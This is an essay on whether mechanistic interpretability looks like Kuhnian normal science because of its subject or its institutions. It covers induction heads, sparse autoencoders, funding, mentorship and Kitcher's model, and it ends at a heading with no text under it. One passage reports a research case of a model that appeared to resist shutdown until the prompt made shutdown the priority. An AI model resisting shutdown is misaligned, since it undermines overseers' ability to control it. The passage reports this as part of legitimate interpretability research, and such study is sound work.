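# Why mechanistic interpretability looks like normal science: the nature of the subject, or its institutions?

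## What mechanistic interpretability is and why it resembles normal science

Mechanistic interpretability, or interpretability for short, is the branch of AI research that explains a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. Practitioners often compare the work to reverse engineering. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) divides it into three steps: break the network into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test the hypothesis. Developers design the training process that produces a network's abilities, so a company can build and sell a network without being able to describe how it works. Some researchers study these systems out of curiosity. Many hope to make them safer, for instance by detecting deception that a system's answers do not reveal, and they count interpretability as part of AI alignment, the effort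 to make AI systems pursue the aims that people intend.

Interpretability looks different from most other alignment research because it has textbook cases, standard tools, a technical vocabulary, and papers that start where earlier papers stopped. The historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn called research of this kind normal science in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). The resemblance might come from the subject, since a researcher can read every number inside a network and run experiments on it quickly and cheaply. It might also come from institutions, such as the laboratories that pay for the work, the programmes that train newcomers and the prestige that attaches to the results. Judging between these explanations requires knowing what the work consists of and how far the resemblance goes.

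### A small circuit

A language model receives a text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every token that might come next. In an example from *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), a text mentions "Michael Jordan" and some sentences later reaches "Michael" again. A competent model gives "Jordan" a high probability. It may have memorized the pair, which is common in the training data, but models also continue repeated sequences of completely random tokens that appeared in no training text. Part of the explanation is a mechanism called the induction head, which *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) made famous.

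A model's weights are the numbers that training has fixed. Its activations are the numbers that it computes from those weights and one particular text. Most language models are transformers, which keep a running list of activations, the residual stream, for every token position. Each layer adds something to the list. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of the field, write the state after layer ℓ as

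h(ℓ) = h(0) + Σ [Attn(k) + MLP(k)], with k running from 1 to ℓ,

where h(0) represents the token itself, Attn(k) is the contribution of layer k's attention heads, and MLP(k) is that of a block of simple units called neurons. (They leave out a rescaling step.) Since the total is a sum, a researcher can ask what each term contributed. The attention heads are the parts that move information between positions. A head computes a "query" at the current position and a "key" at each earlier one, and copies information from the positions where key and query match best.

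Induction takes two heads in different layers. At "Jordan", a head in an early layer copies information from the previous position, so the residual stream at "Jordan" now also records that the previous token was "Michael". At the second "Michael", a head in a later layer computes a query that matches any position whose previous token was "Michael". The best match is "Jordan", so the head copies that token's identity forward, and the probability of "Jordan" rises. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that one layer could not do this because "Jordan" and the second "Michael" share no information at the start.

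In this example, "the previous token was Michael" is a feature, a property of the input that the network represents internally. Barez and colleagues define a feature more precisely as a geometric structure in activation space that predicts a concept's presence and causally affects it. In practice, researchers mostly look for a direction in that space. The two heads and the link between them form a circuit, a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation.

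One way to check this is to train a probe, a simple classifier that learns to predict from the activations at many positions whether the previous token was "Michael". A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not whether the network uses it. To test that, researchers can use activation patching. They run the model on a second text that has "Robert Jordan" in place of "Michael Jordan", and record what the early head adds at "Jordan". Then they run the original text again and substitute the recorded activations at that one point. If the account of the circuit is right, the later head no longer has a match to copy from, and the probability of "Jordan" should fall even though the text still reads "Michael Jordan".

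The neurons are harder to interpret than the heads in this example. A vocabulary may contain tens of thousands of tokens, and "the previous token was X" is a separate feature for each, but the residual stream at one position may hold only a few thousand numbers. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks represent more features than they have neurons by letting the features overlap. The overlap does little harm as long as few features are active at once, which is the case here because only one token can come directly before another. Superposition would also explain why single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity.

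Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to undo the overlap. An SAE is a second network that learns to rebuild an activation x out of a large dictionary of directions d:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ.

Training an SAE penalises reconstruction error and, usually, the total size of the coefficients f, which pushes most of them to zero on any given input. Researchers hope that each direction then stands for one thing, for example that the previous token was "Michael". Barez and colleagues warn that many of the features SAEs extract may turn out to be illusory or to have no causal role.

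### Kuhn's account

Kuhn defined normal science as research "firmly based upon one or more past scientific achievements" that a community accepts for a time as its foundation. Such an achievement must be striking enough to draw people away from rival approaches, and must leave them plenty to do. Kuhn called it a paradigm, but he used the word loosely and was criticized for it. In the wide sense, a paradigm is whatever the members of a field share, including concepts, methods, standards and instruments. In the narrow sense, it is an exemplar, a concrete past solution that newcomers learn from. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, exemplars suggest new puzzles, suggest how to approach them, and set the standard for judging an answer.

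Without a paradigm, schools compete. Until the end of the seventeenth century, some writers on optics thought light was particles given off by bodies, others thought it was a change in the medium between the object and the eye, and each felt obliged to rebuild the subject from its foundations. Newton's *Opticks* gave the field a common starting point. Once scientists can take the foundations for granted, they turn to puzzles. Kuhn used the word in its ordinary sense, which covers jigsaws and crosswords. A puzzle is sure to have a solution, and there are rules about what counts as one. It need not matter to anyone outside the field. A cure for cancer or a lasting peace matters enormously but may not be a puzzle, because it may have no solution. Kuhn thought normal science appears to advance so fast partly because scientists pick problems that a clever enough person can be expected to solve.

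A paradigm does not have to be true to support productive normal science. Physicists who believed in caloric, a supposed fluid of heat, devised several explanations of why compression warms a gas and many experiments to choose between them. Caloric theory, which physicists later abandoned, shaped both the design of those experiments and the interpretation of their results.

Some puzzles remain unsolved after repeated attempts. Scientists at first ignore these anomalies or explain them away. If troublesome anomalies accumulate until scientists lose confidence in the paradigm, the field is in crisis, and its members argue about fundamentals again and look for a new paradigm.

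### How far the resemblance goes

Interpretability has exemplars, such as the induction head. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) presents it as "a canonical example" of circuit discovery, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) teaches it under the heading "The Prototypical Circuit". Barez and colleagues use it as a case study in three chapters, on features, circuits and learning. It has also led to puzzles of Kuhn's kind. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) asked why networks form several induction heads when one might do, and why the heads appear so suddenly in training. They answered by training models on synthetic data and breaking the mechanism into subcircuits. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* simplifies the setting further, to two attention layers with one head each and no MLPs.

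The exemplar is better supported in these small models than in large ones. The 2022 paper aimed to show that induction heads play a major part in large models' general ability to learn from their prompt, a much broader claim than that they copy a surname. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* accepts that induction heads are important in large models but describes the evidence as primarily behavioural. Students can still use the case as a good example to follow while its broadest claim remains open.

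In its vocabulary, the field resembles normal science less than it first appears to. Researchers all write about features and circuits, yet Barez and colleagues find that the literature uses "concept", "feature" and even "mechanistic interpretability" inconsistently. Two researchers may both claim to have found a mechanism when one has shown only that some intervention changes the output and the other has traced the computation that produces it. Because they use the same words, researchers can easily cite a colleague's result without noticing that it concerns something else.

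The best-known list of open problems, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, is an impressive sign of organisation. It has 29 authors, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, MIT, Harvard and many other places, and was organised by the research organisation Apollo Research on behalf of Schmidt Sciences, a funder. Its contents fit Kuhn's description of normal science less well. Researchers doing normal science know what a solution to their puzzle would look like, but several of the listed problems concern the method itself, including how to divide a network into parts at all and what theory would justify the current ways of doing so.

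Mechanistic interpretability has many reviews, shared tools and workshops. Sharkey and colleagues cite nine earlier reviews of the field or of related topics. Barez and colleagues' survey is more than 180 pages long and comes with code notebooks for reproducing key findings. Different research groups use probing, patching and sparse autoencoders, and researchers have automated parts of the search for circuits. Kuhn would have been cautious about some of this, because he observed that specialist journals and societies used to appear when a group first received a paradigm, but only until "the paraphernalia of specialization acquired a prestige of their own". A field today can acquire workshops and surveys because its members or sponsors want it to look like a field.

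For Kuhn, the most important mark of normal science is commitment to the same rules and standards, and interpretability falls short of this. Barez and colleagues report that researchers often validate their methods by intuitive plausibility instead of rigorous tests, and they rank evaluation among the field's most pressing open problems. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, attribute slow progress to the lack of any general way to tell a good explanation from a bad one. They propose criteria from four traditions in the philosophy of science, including Kuhn's own list: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. Researchers also have different goals. Some want interventions that help with safety now and would settle for partial understanding, while others want a complete causal account of what a model computes. Barez and colleagues distinguish six such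 orientations.

Even so, mechanistic interpretability does differ from alignment research in general. Alignment researchers disagree about what the central problem is, what would count as solving it, and which experiments on present systems are relevant to the more capable ones they worry about. A newcomer has to choose a school of thought before choosing a problem, much like a writer on optics before Newton. That is what people mean when they call alignment pre-paradigmatic. Nobody can be sure that alignment's hardest questions have solutions, which also makes them more like Kuhn's example of designing a lasting peace than like a crossword puzzle.

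### The dispute over the label

Many people call interpretability pre-paradigmatic too. Lee Sharkey, first author of the open-problems review, rejects the label in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (June 2025). He argues that the field never had a pre-paradigmatic stage, because it took nearly all its concepts, methods and standards from computational neuroscience and connectionism, the older study of networks of simple units as models of the mind. Researchers in those fields already thought that networks represent things across many neurons and in hierarchies from simple to abstract. Neuroscientists also already disabled parts of the brain, by burning or cooling tissue, to see what changed. Interpretability researchers do the same to parts of a network by setting activations to zero.

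Within this inherited paradigm, Sharkey distinguishes two "waves", or small paradigms. In the first, from about 2012 to 2021, showing that a network contained structure a person could interpret was enough to count as a contribution. Polysemantic neurons were the anomaly that ended it. The second began in 2022, when researchers at Anthropic published a detailed study of superposition in toy models, and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) soon followed as the practical remedy. Sharkey believes this wave is now in crisis too. He complains that nobody has a satisfactory definition of a feature, that larger dictionaries split features that smaller ones keep whole, that the theory doesn't explain why features lie where they do relative to one another, and that SAEs have had mixed results in practical use. He proposes parameter decomposition as a possible way out. This method breaks up a network's weights,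 rather than its activations as SAEs do, into components that should add up to the original weights, with as few and as simple components as possible active on any one input. Sharkey's own team developed the approach, and he says it does not yet amount to a third wave.

Some replies to Sharkey's post question his account of what the field inherited. A commenter with a background in neuroscience objected that raising or lowering some quantity to see what happens is the most basic experiment in any science, and that many of the borrowed ideas date from a time when neuroscience, psychology and AI were hardly separate. Another asked why his history leaves out most earlier work on explainable machine learning. A third said people now use "pre-paradigmatic" for a field with "no remotely satisfactory paradigm" for the parts that really matter, and asked what word Sharkey would use instead.

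Daniel Tan answered that interpretability lacks good paradigms, a case he had already made at some length. He thinks a paradigm should be well supported, general, and able to serve as a basis for further work. In his view, the mathematical description of transformers as sums of contributions from heads and layers does very well on all three criteria but is too low-level, like using only chemistry to answer questions about an animal. He is more critical of the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks represent features as directions. Once a researcher has found a direction, the hypothesis explains the success, but when the search fails, nobody can tell whether the data, the model or the hypothesis is at fault. He considers superposition probably right but unproven, because polysemantic neurons could have other causes.

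Sharkey and Tan both see a common stock of ideas and find it inadequate, so they disagree less than their slogans suggest. Sharkey concedes that the question is partly subjective, and that someone who regards interpretability as a branch of machine learning could validly call it pre-paradigmatic. Kuhn's text supports Sharkey on one point, because Kuhn never required a paradigm to address the problem that matters most to outsiders. He wrote that a paradigm can even insulate a community from socially important problems that do not reduce to puzzles. Interpretability resembles normal science most in its exemplars and tools, and least in its standards of evidence. Kuhn's text supports the critics there, since a group that cannot agree on when an explanation is good has not acquired a paradigm in his full sense.

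If mechanistic interpretability took its concepts ready-made from neuroscience, then the ease of experimenting on networks, a feature of the subject, cannot have produced them, though it may explain why so many researchers adopted them. Adam Shai, replying to Sharkey, argued that researchers have for some years had an intelligent system that is easy to experiment on, and have applied the neuroscientists' framework to it with limited results. He took this as weak evidence that the framework is wrong. Sharkey thought current ideas were closer to correct than Shai did.

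### Three things to explain

The question "Why does interpretability look like normal science?" combines three questions that may have different answers. The first is about growth in people, papers and money. The second is about why the field looks cumulative, with its shared vocabulary, its exemplars, and papers that cite and extend one another. The third is about real accumulation, meaning findings that survive testing and that later work depends on. An explanation of growth need not explain the other two, since funding can produce more papers without making their findings true.

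A growing field can appear to accumulate knowledge without doing so. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give an example from earlier work by Wu and colleagues. Chughtai and colleagues in 2023 and Stander and colleagues in 2024 analysed the same algorithmic task, and each group published what appeared to be a valid mechanistic explanation of the same model. The two papers share a problem and a style of explanation, but their proposed mechanisms are inconsistent with each other, so at least one of the explanations is wrong. A hundred such pairs would make a large literature with many citations between the papers, and readers would still not know how the models work.

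## The competing explanations and what each predicts

The field's growth, its appearance of being cumulative, and its real accumulation of knowledge might each come from the networks themselves or from the people and organisations around them. Epistemic explanations appeal to the subject and the methods it permits, while institutional ones appeal to money, jobs, training, publication or status. A sensible account will probably use both, but stating each in its strongest form makes it easier to see what evidence would count for or against it.

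### What the subject permits

The epistemic explanation starts with researchers' access to what they study. Anyone who has the file that stores a network can read all its weights and compute its activations on any text. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) compares this to a physicist who knew the fundamental particles and forces perfectly and could measure and move every atom at will. In a July 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, contrasted this with neuroscience, where researchers can put probes into a living brain or dissect a dead one but struggle to record every neuron and connection.

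Kuhn's puzzles are sure to have solutions, and full access to the model provides part of that assurance. When a model completes "Michael" with "Jordan", it computes the answer from the numbers in its file and the input text, so a complete account exists at the level of arithmetic. It is less certain that there is also an account a person could understand. The features researchers want to find are not written in the file, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi liken them to subatomic particles, which physicists had to posit before they could detect them. Their Principle of Explanatory Optimism is the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms by which networks generalise, and they argue that mechanistic interpretability is intractable if the conjecture is false. Researchers therefore have to assume that an understandable account exists, though confidence in that assumption may serve day-to-day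 puzzle-solving as well as proof would.

Researchers can also intervene exactly. A network computes the same activations every time it processes the same text, so any difference in the output after patching must come from the patch. Nobody can rerun a human brain in identical conditions with one neuron altered. Exact intervention gives researchers something like Kuhn's rules for judging a solution. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it yields the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's activations layer by layer. A critic with access to the activations can apply the stricter standard. Repeatability also helps researchers build on earlier work, because two groups that download the same model have identical specimens, which biologists can only approximate with inbred mice.

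An exact experiment can still be open to interpretation. Nanda's example is a paper from David Bau's group, which altered a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Asked for directions to the tower, the model described how to get to Rome by train, as if the researchers had replaced one fact with another. They might instead have added a new record strong enough to override the old one. Later work found a sign of this. If a prompt mentions the Eiffel Tower and then asks where Barack Obama was born, the altered model may answer "Rome". The episode partly supports the epistemic explanation, because other researchers could easily test the claim and did. It also shows that a good group can overinterpret a result even when it has readable numbers and clean interventions.

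Researchers make more attempts when each one needs little computing power. According to Nanda, interpretability needs unusually little, mainly because researchers study models that somebody else has already trained. A tool such as a sparse autoencoder takes a lot of computing power to train, but it needs training only once, and many projects can then use it. Small models need even less computing power. In a transcript published by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Nanda describes studying the weights of a small model trained on modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) until he found that it used Fourier transforms and trigonometric identities. Students and independent researchers can work on puzzles like this, which helps explain the field's growth. But Nanda thinks that interpreting small algorithmic tasks is no longer very productive, though some people still do it.

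Finally, the subject divides into small projects. A question about one behaviour of one model is narrow enough that a researcher can hope for a result or a clear failure within weeks, whereas the question of how to supervise a system more capable than its supervisors has no natural limits. Small projects suit beginners, who can repeat an exemplar, vary it slightly and quickly find out whether they have understood it. They also make it easy for researchers to take up questions that earlier papers left open, which is much of what makes a field look cumulative.

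Several of these advantages are not unique to interpretability, which is a problem for this explanation. Nanda's team investigated a model that seemed to resist being shut down. They read its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, and guessed that it was unsure whether finishing its maths problems mattered more than allowing the shutdown. When they changed the prompt to say that the shutdown took priority, the resistance disappeared. They had solved the puzzle quickly, without looking inside the network. If cheap, fast experiments are enough to produce normal science, research on models' visible behaviour should come to look just as cumulative. The epistemic explanation therefore has to rely mostly on readable internals and exact interventions on them to account for why interpretability stands out.

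### Task uncertainty

These features all reduce task uncertainty, the sociologist Richard Whitley's term for the difficulty of predicting what research will involve and yield. Pfeffer (1993), in *Barriers to the Advance of Organizational Science*, quotes Whitley's argument that scientists who can predict the outcomes of tasks can plan work in advance, divide it and coordinate it across employers. Interpretability researchers coordinate in this way, as in the review by Sharkey and colleagues.

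Whitley distinguished technical uncertainty, about whether a method will work as intended, from strategic uncertainty, about which problems and results matter. He noted that scientists may standardise their techniques and still dispute the significance of what they find. This describes interpretability well, since a researcher can predict fairly accurately what a patching experiment will involve, but much less accurately whether colleagues will regard the result as an explanation. The nature of the subject accounts for the shared techniques but doesn't settle the strategic questions, so any agreement about those must come from something else.

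Pfeffer, who studies organisations at Stanford, asked what that source might be. He accepted that people are probably harder to predict than light waves, and that this limits agreement in the social sciences. But economists also study people, and they agree with one another far more than organisation theorists do. Within organisation theory, he found an exception in population ecology, the study of how kinds of organisations appear and die out. Its researchers mostly shared one statistical method, one computer program and a view of which problem came next. Political scientists ranked lowest for consensus in a survey published in 1972, then adopted many of the methods and assumptions of economics and came to agree much more, although their subject had not become any easier.

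Pfeffer concluded that elites partly create and impose consensus by controlling journals, good jobs and methodological standards. Parts of this rest on personal observation, and he said that the history of how consensus arose in fields such as economics still needed study. Still, the cases show that a field can come to look much more like normal science without its subject becoming any easier or harder. Pfeffer also thought that knowledge can accumulate only with some consensus, because researchers who dispute every assumption cannot build on one another's work. If he was right, the consensus that institutions impose could help a field accumulate knowledge as well as appear to do so.

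### Five institutional mechanisms

The most obvious institutional mechanism is investment by frontier laboratories, the companies that train the most capable AI models. They expect to benefit from knowing what happens inside their products, so they hire researchers and give them computing power and access to models that outsiders cannot inspect. Those researchers produce tools, terms and striking examples. Outsiders adopt them because they are available, and soon much of the literature shares a vocabulary.

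*A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy*, a 2024 forum post by a writer called plex, suggests an unflattering motive for companies' investment in interpretability. At its peak, the space race took 4.4% of the US federal budget. This surprised plex until a friend pointed out that landing a rocket at a chosen spot on the moon takes much the same technology as landing one on a Soviet city. Plex suggests that companies may likewise value interpretability because it shows where their models are inefficient, while the researchers believe they are doing pure safety work. The main evidence is a remark by the designers of an efficient type of network that they used interpretability benchmarks to guide their design. This shows that the work can have commercial uses, but it is weak evidence of why any company pays for it. Whatever the motive, laboratory investment readily explains the field's growth and,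 through shared tools, why its work looks cumulative. It explains real accumulation only if the tools and access help researchers reach conclusions that survive testing.

Officers at foundations and other grant-makers have to compare proposals on problems that nobody knows how to solve, and will be tempted by those that promise definite experiments and a result before the grant ends. Applicants notice this and write such proposals, so their topics converge. Foundations may also give the field a common agenda by paying for reviews and lists of open problems, as Schmidt Sciences did. Grant-making could explain growth outside the companies and part of why the field looks cumulative. It would add to real accumulation if funders also paid people to check results. However, funders who prefer research they can judge are themselves responding to tractability. Their preferences would be an independent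 cause only if they favoured interpretability over other work that is equally easy to judge.

Mentorship shapes the field through the number of people it trains as well as the ideas it passes on. Through MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced researchers, Nanda takes on about eight people every six months. Sixteen a year is a large intake for one mentor in a field that he puts at a couple of hundred people, even if many of them leave. They learn from the same exemplars, use the same code and cite the same papers, and some become mentors themselves. Of the five mechanisms, mentorship best explains why the field looks cumulative, because exemplars pass mainly from person to person. It can multiply the field's growth, but it depends on a supply of people who want to be taught. Whether it helps the field accumulate real knowledge depends on the mentor, who may teach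 people to distrust attractive results or may pass on a mistake.

Career legibility is how easily an outsider, such as an employer or funder, can judge a person's work. A newcomer with an interpretability project can show code, graphs and a claim that an engineer can examine. Someone who has spent a year on the foundations of alignment may have only an essay that few employers know how to assess. Newcomers who need a job may therefore choose interpretability even if they think another problem is more important. In a note added later to *A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy*, plex reports two versions of this idea from commenters: interpretability trains people for ordinary machine-learning jobs, and laboratories can evaluate it with skills they already have. Career legibility explains the field's growth. It also helps make the field look cumulative, since extending a known result with a known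 tool is a safe way to impress an outsider. It does little to make the field actually cumulative, because employers seldom repeat an applicant's experiments.

In plex's account, prestige spreads because people copy those who seem to be doing well, and interpretability researchers show signs of doing well, such as money, confidence and a growing number of allies. Their success attracts ambitious people, whose own success attracts more. But this prestige is limited to certain circles. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) wrote that everyone in the field is used to responses ranging from scepticism to dismissal. He was writing for a meeting organised by Anthropic and the interpretability company Goodfire, so the field evidently had admirers as well. Anyone offering a prestige explanation has to specify whose admiration counts, and the explanation will work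 better for someone hoping to join a frontier laboratory than for a machine-learning academic. It can explain growth and fashions in method, but whether prestige adds to real accumulation depends on what people have to do to earn it.

### Credit and crowding

Rewards of this kind can also improve research. *New Approaches to the Division of Cognitive Labor* describes how grants, prizes and prestige lead scientists to spread themselves over different approaches without anybody planning it. The classic model is that of Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, who imagined a community of N chemists trying to discover the structure of an important molecule by one of two methods. If n of them use method i, the chance that it succeeds is

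pᵢ(1 − e^(−kn)),

where pᵢ is the most the method could achieve with unlimited workers and k measures how fast it responds to effort. For simplicity Kitcher assumed that at most one method can succeed.

Chemists who care only about the truth, and who each choose the more promising method, will all choose the same one. The community would do better to hedge, with

n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

people on method 1. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 100 chemists, k is 0.1, and the two methods have maximum chances of 60% and 30%. If everyone uses method 1, the community has a 60% chance of success. With 53 people on method 1 and 47 on method 2, the chance rises to about 89%. Now suppose that the chemists want a prize, and that everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of winning it. Some will move to the less promising method because it has fewer competitors. They settle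 at about 67 and 33, and the community's chance of success is again about 89%.

In Kitcher's example, the pure truth-seekers crowded together and the prize-hunters spread out, so a concentration of alignment researchers in interpretability does not by itself show that money and fashion drew them there. Prizes do not always spread researchers out, however. If the alternatives to a method achieve little until a critical mass of people work on them, a large community of prize-hunters can get stuck on that method because nobody gains by leaving alone. Kitcher's remedy was for a laboratory director to move a whole group at once. A neglected approach to alignment might likewise be unable to reward the first few people who try it, in which case the concentration on interpretability would persist even if many researchers thought it excessive.

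Kitcher also assumed that everyone can recognise a correct answer once somebody has found it. Interpretability researchers often can't, because they lack agreed standards for a good explanation. A prize may then go to the most attractive answer, and competition for credit will produce attractive answers. How much prestige contributes to real accumulation therefore depends partly on an epistemic factor, the quality of the available tests.

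### Why an institutional cause does not make a finding false

Showing that a company paid for a finding does not show that the finding is false. Judging a claim by its origin is called the genetic fallacy. Suppose a company paid for the discovery of a circuit to sell more software. If patching the early attention head still removes the later head's match, the evidence for the circuit is as good as it would be without the commercial motive.

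The sociologist David Bloor's principle of symmetry, quoted in *Scientific Rationality and the "Even Stronger Program"*, requires that "the same types of cause would explain, say, true and false beliefs". Bloor did not claim that social causes work alone, or that every belief has the same single cause. For interpretability, the principle rules out explaining sound papers by how easy networks are to study and unsound ones by laboratories' desire for publicity. The two groups who published incompatible mechanisms for the same model both had full access to it. Easy access and a salary can each contribute to errors as well as discoveries.

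Bloor also wanted sociologists to explain their own beliefs in the same way. Critics of interpretability have incentives too, since many favour other kinds of alignment research, which compete for the same recruits and grants. One critic, plex, argues that interpretability misses the most dangerous problem. The critics' incentives don't refute their criticism, just as being paid by a laboratory doesn't refute a researcher's findings about a circuit.

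A rival approach gives reasons priority over social causes. Lakatos, in *History of Science and Its Rational Reconstructions*, argued that historians should use a philosophy of scientific method to reconstruct the "internal history" of a science, the part that makes sense as a rational response to problems and evidence. External history then explains what is left over. On this approach, the turn to sparse autoencoders looks internal, because researchers wanted a remedy for an anomaly, polysemantic neurons. The speed and scale of the turn may have had external causes, since only a company could train large dictionaries on its own unreleased models. The dividing line depends on the philosophy of method, and a historian who accepts many kinds of reasons as good ones will leave little for institutions to explain except mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Social Dimensions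 of Scientific Knowledge* (2002) notes that historians of science have been moving away from purely internal histories.

Lakatos was right that one should find out what reasons researchers had for their work before explaining it by their salaries, but Bloor was also right that good reasons don't rule out the influence of a salary. Most researchers have both good reasons and a salary, so finding one is poor evidence that the other had no influence.

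It matters who sponsored a result that nobody has checked yet. If a sponsor publishes its successes but not its failures, readers see an unrepresentative sample and should trust each success a little less. Once an independent group has repeated the experiment, it matters much less who sponsored the original.

### Why funding and output rise together

Both explanations predict that the best-funded topics in alignment will produce the most papers. Readable networks yield results, which attract money. The money pays for computing power, shared code and trained autoencoders, which make the networks easier to study and lead to further results. Tractability and money both add to the number of papers that share a vocabulary and cite one another. Pfeffer described a similar loop for whole disciplines, in which fields with more consensus win more resources and use them to develop further.

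Statistical adjustment would not solve the problem. Comparing equally tractable topics to see whether the better-funded ones produce more would hide part of funding's effect, because today's tractability depends partly on tools that earlier funding paid for. Comparing equally funded topics would hide part of tractability's effect, because tractability raises output partly by attracting funds.

Some of the tractability of neural networks was always there, and some was added by people. Long before mechanistic interpretability had a name, anyone with the file could read a network's weights, and researchers were already training probes. By Wiblin's estimate, though, the field grew from a handful of people to potentially hundreds in about five years. Because the weights were readable throughout, their readability cannot by itself explain why the growth came when it did. A defender of the institutional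 explanation would cite new teams, grants and training programmes. A defender of the epistemic explanation would say that networks became capable enough to be worth explaining, and that outsiders could download good ones.

### Why there is no single institutional share

We probably can't say what percentage of interpretability's success is due to its institutions, because their effect depends on the nature of the subject. Researchers would discover little without both networks they can make sense of and the money and time to study them.

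Suppose output is the product E × I, where E stands for the advantages of the subject and I for those of the institutions, and each equals 1 when there is no special advantage. If E is 2 and I is 3, output is 6, a gain of 5 over the baseline of 1. Without the institutional advantage, output would fall to 2, a loss of 4. Without the subject's advantage, it would fall to 3, a loss of 3. Institutions therefore seem responsible for four fifths of the gain and the subject for three fifths, which add up to more than the whole gain.

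The institutional share also depends on the order in which the advantages are added. If the epistemic advantage comes first, it raises output from 1 to 2, and institutions then add 4, or 80% of the total gain. If institutions come first, they raise output from 1 to 3, which is 40% of the gain, and the epistemic advantage adds the other 3. The average of the two shares, 60%, might be a fair way to divide the credit, but it is not a fact about the field, because nothing in the example makes it more correct than either order.

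Questions that name a specific change and something to measure have answers, at least in principle. For example, how many interpretability papers would exist if no frontier laboratory had set up a team but the same models had been available to download? If a sponsor had spent its interpretability budget on another alignment problem, would that problem now have exemplars and standard tools? How many of today's findings would researchers still have made with half the people? The answers may differ for how much the field grows, how cumulative it looks and how much knowledge it actually accumulates, since a sponsor could be essential to one and nearly irrelevant to another.

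### How much a piece of evidence should count

Evidence favours one explanation over another only if it was more likely under the first. By Bayes' rule, the new probability of a hypothesis is proportional to its old probability multiplied by its likelihood, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true.

There are three hypotheses about what real accumulation requires: the subject's advantages are enough, institutional advantages are enough, or both are needed. Each starts with a probability of one third, and the likelihoods that follow are illustrative. Spending and output rise together, which has a probability of 0.9 under each hypothesis. Because this observation is equally likely under all three, their probabilities stay at one third.

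Next suppose that a large sponsor withdraws and independent researchers go on producing findings that survive testing. If the likelihood of this is 0.7 when the subject is enough, 0.1 when institutions are enough and 0.3 when accumulation needs both, the three probabilities become 64%, 9% and 27%. But if the researchers were still using tools that the sponsor had paid for, their success would be less surprising on the view that accumulation needs both, and its likelihood might be 0.6 instead of 0.3. The probabilities would then be 50%, 7% and 43%, and the purely epistemic view would lose much of its apparent support.

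The rule also shows why similar pieces of evidence should not each count in full. If ten people who trained under the same mentor all credit the field's success to quick feedback, they may be repeating what he taught them.

### Tests that could separate the explanations

Five kinds of evidence could distinguish between the explanations better than a comparison of spending with output. The table shows what each explanation predicts if it alone is true, so the contrasts are likely to be sharper than in practice.

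| Test | Epistemic prediction | Institutional prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | New methods and results come before large spending, and growth follows them | Growth follows new teams, grants and training programmes, without a preceding advance in methods |
| Work outside sponsors | People without sponsors' money or tools regularly produce results that others rely on | Sponsored teams produce nearly all the important results, and outsiders mostly apply them |
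| Replication | Most findings survive, because errors are cheap to find | Citations and shared terms accumulate faster than findings that survive |
| Matched comparison | With equal funding, fields with harder experiments accumulate less | With equal tractability, fields with less money and prestige look less cumulative |
| Sponsor withdrawal | Work slows but continues in the same direction | People and topics follow the money |

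Timing is mainly useful for testing explanations of the field's growth, and it can mislead because sponsors try to anticipate results. A company that expects a method to work may hire people before there is anything to publish, so the money comes first even though the method's promise attracted it. Dates are more informative when they show what the sponsor already knew when it committed the money.

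It is hard to tell which work was done independently of sponsors. A graduate student may have no grant from a laboratory but still depend on one company's open model, another company's autoencoder and a mentor employed by a third. A paper's listed affiliations are therefore a poor guide to who depended on whom. The best evidence for the epistemic explanation would be findings that needed neither a sponsor's money nor its tools, and that sponsored teams later built on.

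Replication directly tests whether the field is accumulating real knowledge, but it is only indirect evidence about why the field is growing. If most findings failed to replicate, the subject could still explain why so many people enter the field, since easy experiments produce satisfying results whether or not the conclusions hold. If most findings held up, institutions might be part of the reason, because they pay people to check them. Unlike replication, most indicators of a mature science cannot distinguish real accumulation from its appearance. Pfeffer describes several of these indicators, including the length of dissertations, the share of references from the previous five years and the longest chain of courses in which each is a prerequisite for the next. A scale built from such indicators correlated above 0.8 with academics' rankings of consensus in seven fields. But these indicators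 track agreement, and scientists can agree on a false theory, as physicists who believed in caloric did.

No other field differs from interpretability only in funding or only in tractability. Research on models' visible behaviour is still a useful comparison, because its experiments are cheap and give quick feedback without access to the models' internals. If it became equally cumulative with similar support, readable weights would seem less important than the epistemic explanation implies. Similarly, a field with equally good experiments but poorer teaching materials would help test how much mentorship matters. These comparisons have to allow for age, since a field three years younger will have fewer exemplars whatever its subject is like.

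Sponsor withdrawal comes closest to an experiment, because the funding changes while the networks stay as readable as before. But if a laboratory gives up a method because its results were disappointing, the drop in papers that follows has an epistemic cause, even though management made the decision. Code, trained autoencoders and experienced people also remain for some time after the money has gone, so an early count of papers would understate what the sponsor had contributed. What the researchers work on next is more informative. Someone who keeps working on the same problem with a smaller budget probably thinks it can be solved. A whole group that changes topic within a few months of its director doing so is behaving like the laboratories in Kitcher's model.

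## What studies of other sciences show about money, status and research topics

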